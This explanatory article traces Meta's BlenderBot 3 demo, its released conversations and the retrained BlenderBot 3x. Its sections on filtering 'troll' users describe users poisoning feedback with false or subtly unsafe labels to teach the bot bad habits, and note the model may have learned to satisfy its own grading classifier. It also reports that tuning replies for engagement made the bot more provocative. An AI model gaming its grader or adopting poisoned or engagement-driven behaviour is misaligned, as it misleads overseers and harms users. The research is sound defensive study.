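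This supports the case for a public demo, since the small trial had understated how hostile conversations would be. It also means that a safety score from one audience may not hold for another. Users flagged a smaller share of replies after the launch (0.11%, down from 0.16%) even as conversations became more hostile, which is another reason to distrust flags as a measure.

Page design may also affect how users behave. In LIGHT, an earlier role-playing game from the same laboratory, users received a score for playing a character well, and most behaved well. On the BlenderBot site, people knew they were talking to a bot and often set out to test it.

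Behrooz, Ngan and nine colleagues, including Shuster, studied the BlenderBot page more closely in *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (2023; HCI is human-computer interaction). They paid 40 people in the United States $100 each for a 90-minute remote session. Participants chatted with the bot for 10 to 20 minutes while thinking aloud, then answered 14 questions on a five-point scale and gave an interview. The page included a simple cartoon face for half of them.

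The clearest effect was on emotional awareness, which participants rated 3.5 on average with the face and 2.5 without it. A gap that large would be very unlikely if the face made no difference. Participants also rated the bot more engaging with the face, at 3.8 versus 3.2, but this result was borderline. Friendliness ratings were nearly the same, at 4.2 with the face and 4.1 without it. Willingness to give feedback was 4.1 with the face and 3.6 without it, but with 20 people in each group that difference could easily be chance.

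Xu and colleagues overstate this study's results when they cite it as evidence that a friendly face "can help engage users in friendly conversations". The questionnaire measured what people thought of the bot, not how politely they treated it. Participants also had little reason to misbehave, since they were paid and a researcher was listening.

The interviews better explain why so few users flag anything. One participant said, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it. I'm not looking to [evaluate] it." Users had to interrupt the conversation to give feedback, so a more engaging bot might receive less feedback. Behrooz and colleagues suggested asking for it when the topic changes or the user seems less absorbed. They also recommended giving explanations and warnings in a different voice from the bot's, so that people can tell the system's messages from the character's.

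### How long the demo ran

Meta kept BlenderBot 3 running for months, whereas Microsoft had taken its chatbot Tay offline within 48 hours in 2016, after it praised Hitler. The public release of user data contains more than 353,000 conversations. The analysis up to 17 November covers about 228,000 of them, so more than a third came later. The team also tested the retrained model, BlenderBot 3x, on the same website and collected feedback from 957 conversations.

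Meta does not seem to have announced when or why it closed the demo. In September 2025, the project page by Shuster and colleagues still described the demo as live. But the page also listed the release of user conversations as "coming next", two years after Meta had published them, so the page is weak evidence that the demo was still running.

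## The released user conversations and BlenderBot 3x

In June 2023 Meta published conversations from the BlenderBot 3 website, together with a paper about BlenderBot 3x, a new model trained on them. Xu and colleagues report that the release contains about 5.9 million messages and 154,000 items of feedback. The introduction to their paper gives slightly higher totals of 6.2 million messages in 353,000 conversations, and 155,000 items of feedback. Meta also released crowdworkers' judgements of about 23,000 messages, usually three per message.

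By then, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had also produced inappropriate replies, but academics had no access to those conversations. Xu and colleagues argued that outsiders needed such data to help fix the problem.

### Consent and de-identification

Users had to accept terms that allowed Meta to release selected conversations for research. They also agreed not to mention personal details such as names, addresses and phone numbers. On its release page, Meta says the people in the data "chose to share", but according to the paper, the checkbox on the website was a way to decline. The difference matters because many people never change a default setting.

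Meta then used software to remove identifying details from the text before crowdworkers saw it. The paper does not explain how the software worked or how often it missed such details.

### What the feedback was worth

Users had reacted to fewer than 5% of the bot's messages. To make use of the rest, the team trained a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people would call a message good or bad.

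A reward model trained on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users was right 80.7% of the time, while one trained on 22,928 labels from crowdworkers was right 88.8% of the time. In a further comparison in the appendix, 1,931 crowdworker labels gave a better reward model (82.5%) than about 80,000 user reactions did. The test favours the crowdworkers somewhat, because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers. It also includes only messages on which all three judges agreed, so accuracy on disputed messages is probably lower.

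User reactions helped a little when crowdworker labels were scarce and hardly at all when they were plentiful. The conversations were therefore more useful than the reactions, but crowdworkers had to be paid to label them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) similarly found that users' reactions in two later datasets helped researchers understand the users but were "noisy as a learning signal".

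### Filtering out hostile users

Some users reward offensive replies as a joke, or to teach the bot bad habits. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to learn from the honest users and ignore the others. They built a test called SafetyMix from crowdworkers' messages with known correct labels. Each simulated user labels about ten messages as safe or unsafe. Half the users are honest, and the other half, the "trolls", give the wrong label 80% of the time. A safety classifier is trained on 200 of these messages and then tested on 1,000 correctly labelled ones.

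The best filter splits the data into several parts, trains a classifier on all but one of them, and compares the classifier's predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. If a user disagrees with the classifier on eight messages out of ten, the filter discards all of that user's messages, but if the user disagrees on only one, it discards just that message.

Without a filter, the final classifier had an error rate of 31%, compared with 4% when every user was honest. The filter cut the error rate from 31% to 12%. Removing every false label, which is possible only when the researchers already know the answers, cut it to 8%. A filter that assessed each message without considering who sent it gave 19%, so it helps to know a user's record.

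Filtering works only while honest labels outnumber false ones. About 40% of the labels in the test are false, so the classifier still mostly learns to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. If most labels were false, the filter would presumably remove the honest users. Filtering also fails against "gaslight trolls", who write only subtly unsafe messages and label all of them safe. Against them, the best filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28%, and none of the other methods did better than no filter. Ju and colleagues thought real users might well behave this way.

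Xu and colleagues describe a simpler filter for BlenderBot 3x, which drops whole users but not individual labels. On SafetyMix, this filter reduced the error rate only to 23%. On the real feedback, it raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. That feedback may not have contained many false labels, since much of it seemed genuine even in adversarial conversations.

### The Cringe loss

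The reward model can label every reply the bot gave on the website as good or bad. The new model learns to imitate the good replies. For the bad ones, the team used the Cringe loss, which Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, including Shuster, introduced in *The CRINGE Loss* (2022). A loss is a number that measures how far a model is from what its trainers want, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it.

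A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and a higher score makes a token more likely. In an invented example, a user says "I failed my driving test" and the bot answers "You are hopeless". After "You are", the model scores "hopeless" at 3, "brave" at 2 and "not" at 1. The Cringe loss picks one of the model's other high-scoring tokens at random, with better odds for higher scores, and treats it as the preferred choice. Say it picks "brave". The loss is then

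log(1 + e^(score of bad token − score of alternative)),

or log(1 + e^1), which is about 1.31. Training lowers the score of "hopeless" and raises that of "brave". Once the scores are 0 and 3, the loss is about 0.05 and there is little left to correct. The same thing happens at every token of the bad reply, including harmless ones such as "You".

An older method, unlikelihood training, only makes the bad token less likely. The Cringe loss also makes an alternative more likely, but that alternative is the model's own guess. If the model's second choice had been "useless", training would have made another insult more likely. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the model is already good enough to offer reasonable alternatives and that users label honestly.

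The team tested Cringe training on a small BlenderBot that had to answer toxic comments from Wikipedia. A classifier rated 59.4% of the original model's replies as safe. Unlikelihood training raised this to 86.7%, and one round of Cringe training raised it to 94.5%. The team then had the model write new replies, labelled them with the classifier and trained on those too, which brought the figure to 99.9%. Since the same classifier labelled the training replies and graded the results, the model may partly have learned to get safe ratings from that classifier, but the method also scored better in a separate check with Perspective.

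### How much better BlenderBot 3x was

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-175B in three rounds of this kind. Crowdworkers then judged replies in 213 conversations held out of the reward model's training. They rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and the share they found inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. The result is good evidence that BlenderBot 3x was better at ordinary conversation, but weak evidence about how it handled hostile users, because the team had picked only conversations with safe contexts.

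People on the website liked it somewhat better too. They gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its replies, compared with 2.12% for the old model, and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, compared with 1.63%. They flagged 0.07% as inappropriate, down from 0.15%, but this comparison covers only 957 conversations. At about 12 bot messages per conversation, 0.07% is eight flags at most.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the Cringe loss. In trials with the 3B model, the reward model classified 83.3% of the original model's replies as good. Training on only good replies raised this to 90.3%, and also training on bad ones with the Cringe loss raised it to 90.4%. Training on the bad replies did bring the model's wording closer to answers that members of the laboratory had written.

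The paper also presents BlenderBot 3x as safer "in challenging situations", based on tests of the 3B model. The team sorted contexts from the website by how adversarial they were and measured the percentage of replies that a safety classifier rated safe.

| 3B model | Safe contexts | Most adversarial contexts | Approved by reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 98.2 | 64.2 | 83.3 |
| Trained on good and bad replies | 97.8 | 59.8 | 90.4 |
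| Plus one stock reply | 100 | 99.4 | 39.7 |
| Plus varied stock replies, discouraged in safe contexts | 100 | 99.6 | 90.4 |

Learning from general feedback made the model more pleasant but no safer. The model became much safer when the team "baked in" safety, an approach the group had first tried in 2020. They replaced unsafe replies in the training data with a stock sentence saying that the subject was sensitive and suggesting another. When the sentence was always the same, the model used it far too often, even in harmless conversations. The team fixed this by working the user's topic into the sentence and by using the Cringe loss to discourage it wherever the context was safe.

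The scores near 100% are less impressive than they look because the team graded the replies with its own updated classifier, which would be likely to pass a stock change of subject. The claim may still be true of the 175B model, but Xu and colleagues did not test it directly. The paper, including its appendix, contains no adversarial test of that model, and its account of the model's training does not mention the stock-reply examples.

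The researchers retrained the safety classifier on labelled messages from the website, and its F1 score on messages from the site rose from 51.4 to 98.4. F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged messages that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe messages that are flagged). The old classifier was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had already screened the bot's replies. Scores barely changed on three older datasets, but fell from 86.2 to 78.7 on adversarial messages that crowdworkers wrote in 2019. The paper nonetheless describes performance on public datasets as "unaffected".

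### Who used the conversations

The clearest reuse of the released conversations is *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), by Pang, Roller and colleagues at New York University and Meta. They wanted to know whether a chatbot could learn from what users did next, without any ratings. They trained classifiers on the conversations to predict whether the user would answer at all, write a long message or sound joyful. The 3B BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and a classifier chose the one most likely to get the desired response from the user.

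| Replies chosen to make the user... | Preference over original (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original model) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| answer at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| write at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| sound joyful, in at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Crowdworkers judged the comparisons, and the preference column shows the percentage the new replies won minus the percentage they lost. A language model labelled the controversial and unfriendly replies, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time. Choosing replies that kept people talking made the bot more provocative, perhaps because an annoyed user often writes back. A company that tunes a chatbot for engagement could make it more provocative without meaning to. Choosing replies for joy made the bot milder, and crowdworkers still preferred it to the original.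 Meta hoped the release would lead to findings like these.

Other uses are harder to find. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) used 81 of the conversations as a test set before the public release, but Shuster co-wrote it, so this was not outside use either. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024), which gathers public conversations between people and models, lists an earlier Meta chatbot dataset but not this one. Much of the neglect is probably because ChatGPT had come out about six months before the release, and researchers wanted to know how people used assistants like it. The BlenderBot data is mostly small talk and provocation with a model that was already out of date.

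### Larger datasets after 2023

Meta described its release as the first of its kind and about ten times the size of earlier ones. Within a year, *WildChat* (Zhao et al., 2024) published a million conversations with OpenAI's models, gathered by offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their transcripts collected. This let academics observe people using a commercial model without the company's records. Another large collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, came from a public demo and a website where visitors compare models. *ShareChat* (Yan et al., 2025) collected conversations that people had made public themselves.

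| Dataset | Conversations | Chatbot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 353,000 | BlenderBot 3 and variants | Meta's public demo |
| WildChat | 1 million, later over 4 million | OpenAI models | Free access in return for transcripts |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million | Many models | Public demo and comparison site |
| ShareChat | over 140,000 | Five commercial chatbots | Links that users had shared |

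None of these datasets is a neutral sample of the public. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) compared seven such datasets, not including BlenderBot's. They trained a classifier to identify which dataset a conversation came from using only the user's messages, and it was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Matching pairs of datasets by topic, task and length reduced accuracy by only three to six percentage points, so the differences go well beyond subject matter. The dataset written by crowdworkers was the easiest to recognise, which supports Meta's original reason for the demo, that paid testers do not talk like the public. The differences between datasets also mean that findings from BlenderBot's users may not hold for other chatbots' users.

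A large dataset can also contain little from each user. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of WildChat's users have only one conversation in it, which makes it hard to study how habits change. Participants in that study instead requested their own ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donated them.

### Privacy and toxic content

Removing names protects people less than it did in 2023, because a language model can now search the web for the person behind a text. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) identified 6 of 24 scientists who mentioned particular projects in interviews that Anthropic published without names. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of search and also identified users of the discussion site Hacker News.

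Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested how much masking helps prevent identification. They generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people, so they knew whom each interview was based on. They then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews from which models could identify the person. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the masked interviews.

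The risk to BlenderBot's users is probably much lower. In Wen and Li's interviews, people with public web pages each say about 800 words, mostly about their work. In an average BlenderBot conversation, the user writes about 11 messages of 10 words each. Even among Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches. But if one BlenderBot conversation in a thousand revealed who wrote it, the release would contain about 350 such conversations. The users consented in 2022, before such tools existed, and the people they mentioned never consented. Meta cannot recall copies of the conversations, just as it cannot recall copies of released model weights.

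Other researchers have been more cautious. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) did not release its chats, although participants had given permission to publish them in anonymised form. The researchers found it hard to remove every identifying clue, such as the year of a promotion followed by a move to a named company.

The release also contains a good deal of abuse. Crowdworkers found 10.3% of users' messages inappropriate, which would be about 250,000 messages in the part of the data that Xu and colleagues analysed. *ToxicChat* (2023) reports a toxicity rate of 7.2% for opening exchanges in another public demo, although its definition is different. The release adds little to the danger of someone training an abusive bot, because abusive text is easy to find online. Meta also supplied a version without any conversation in which the user had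 triggered the safety classifier. The hostile messages are useful for building classifiers, as the retrained classifier's results on this website's data showed, but they are a poor guide to how most people talk to chatbots.

By 2026 some academics could also study conversations with commercial chatbots without reading them. For *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), Shao, Zhao and colleagues wrote questions about 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Anthropic ran the questions through an automated tool and gave the researchers totals and descriptions of groups of conversations. This protects users far better than publishing their words, but the researchers could not follow an individual conversation, and nobody could train a model on the totals as Pang and colleagues trained theirs on BlenderBot's data. To check that the tool labelled conversations correctly, Shao and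 colleagues needed text they could read, so they compared its labels with their own on conversations from WildChat.
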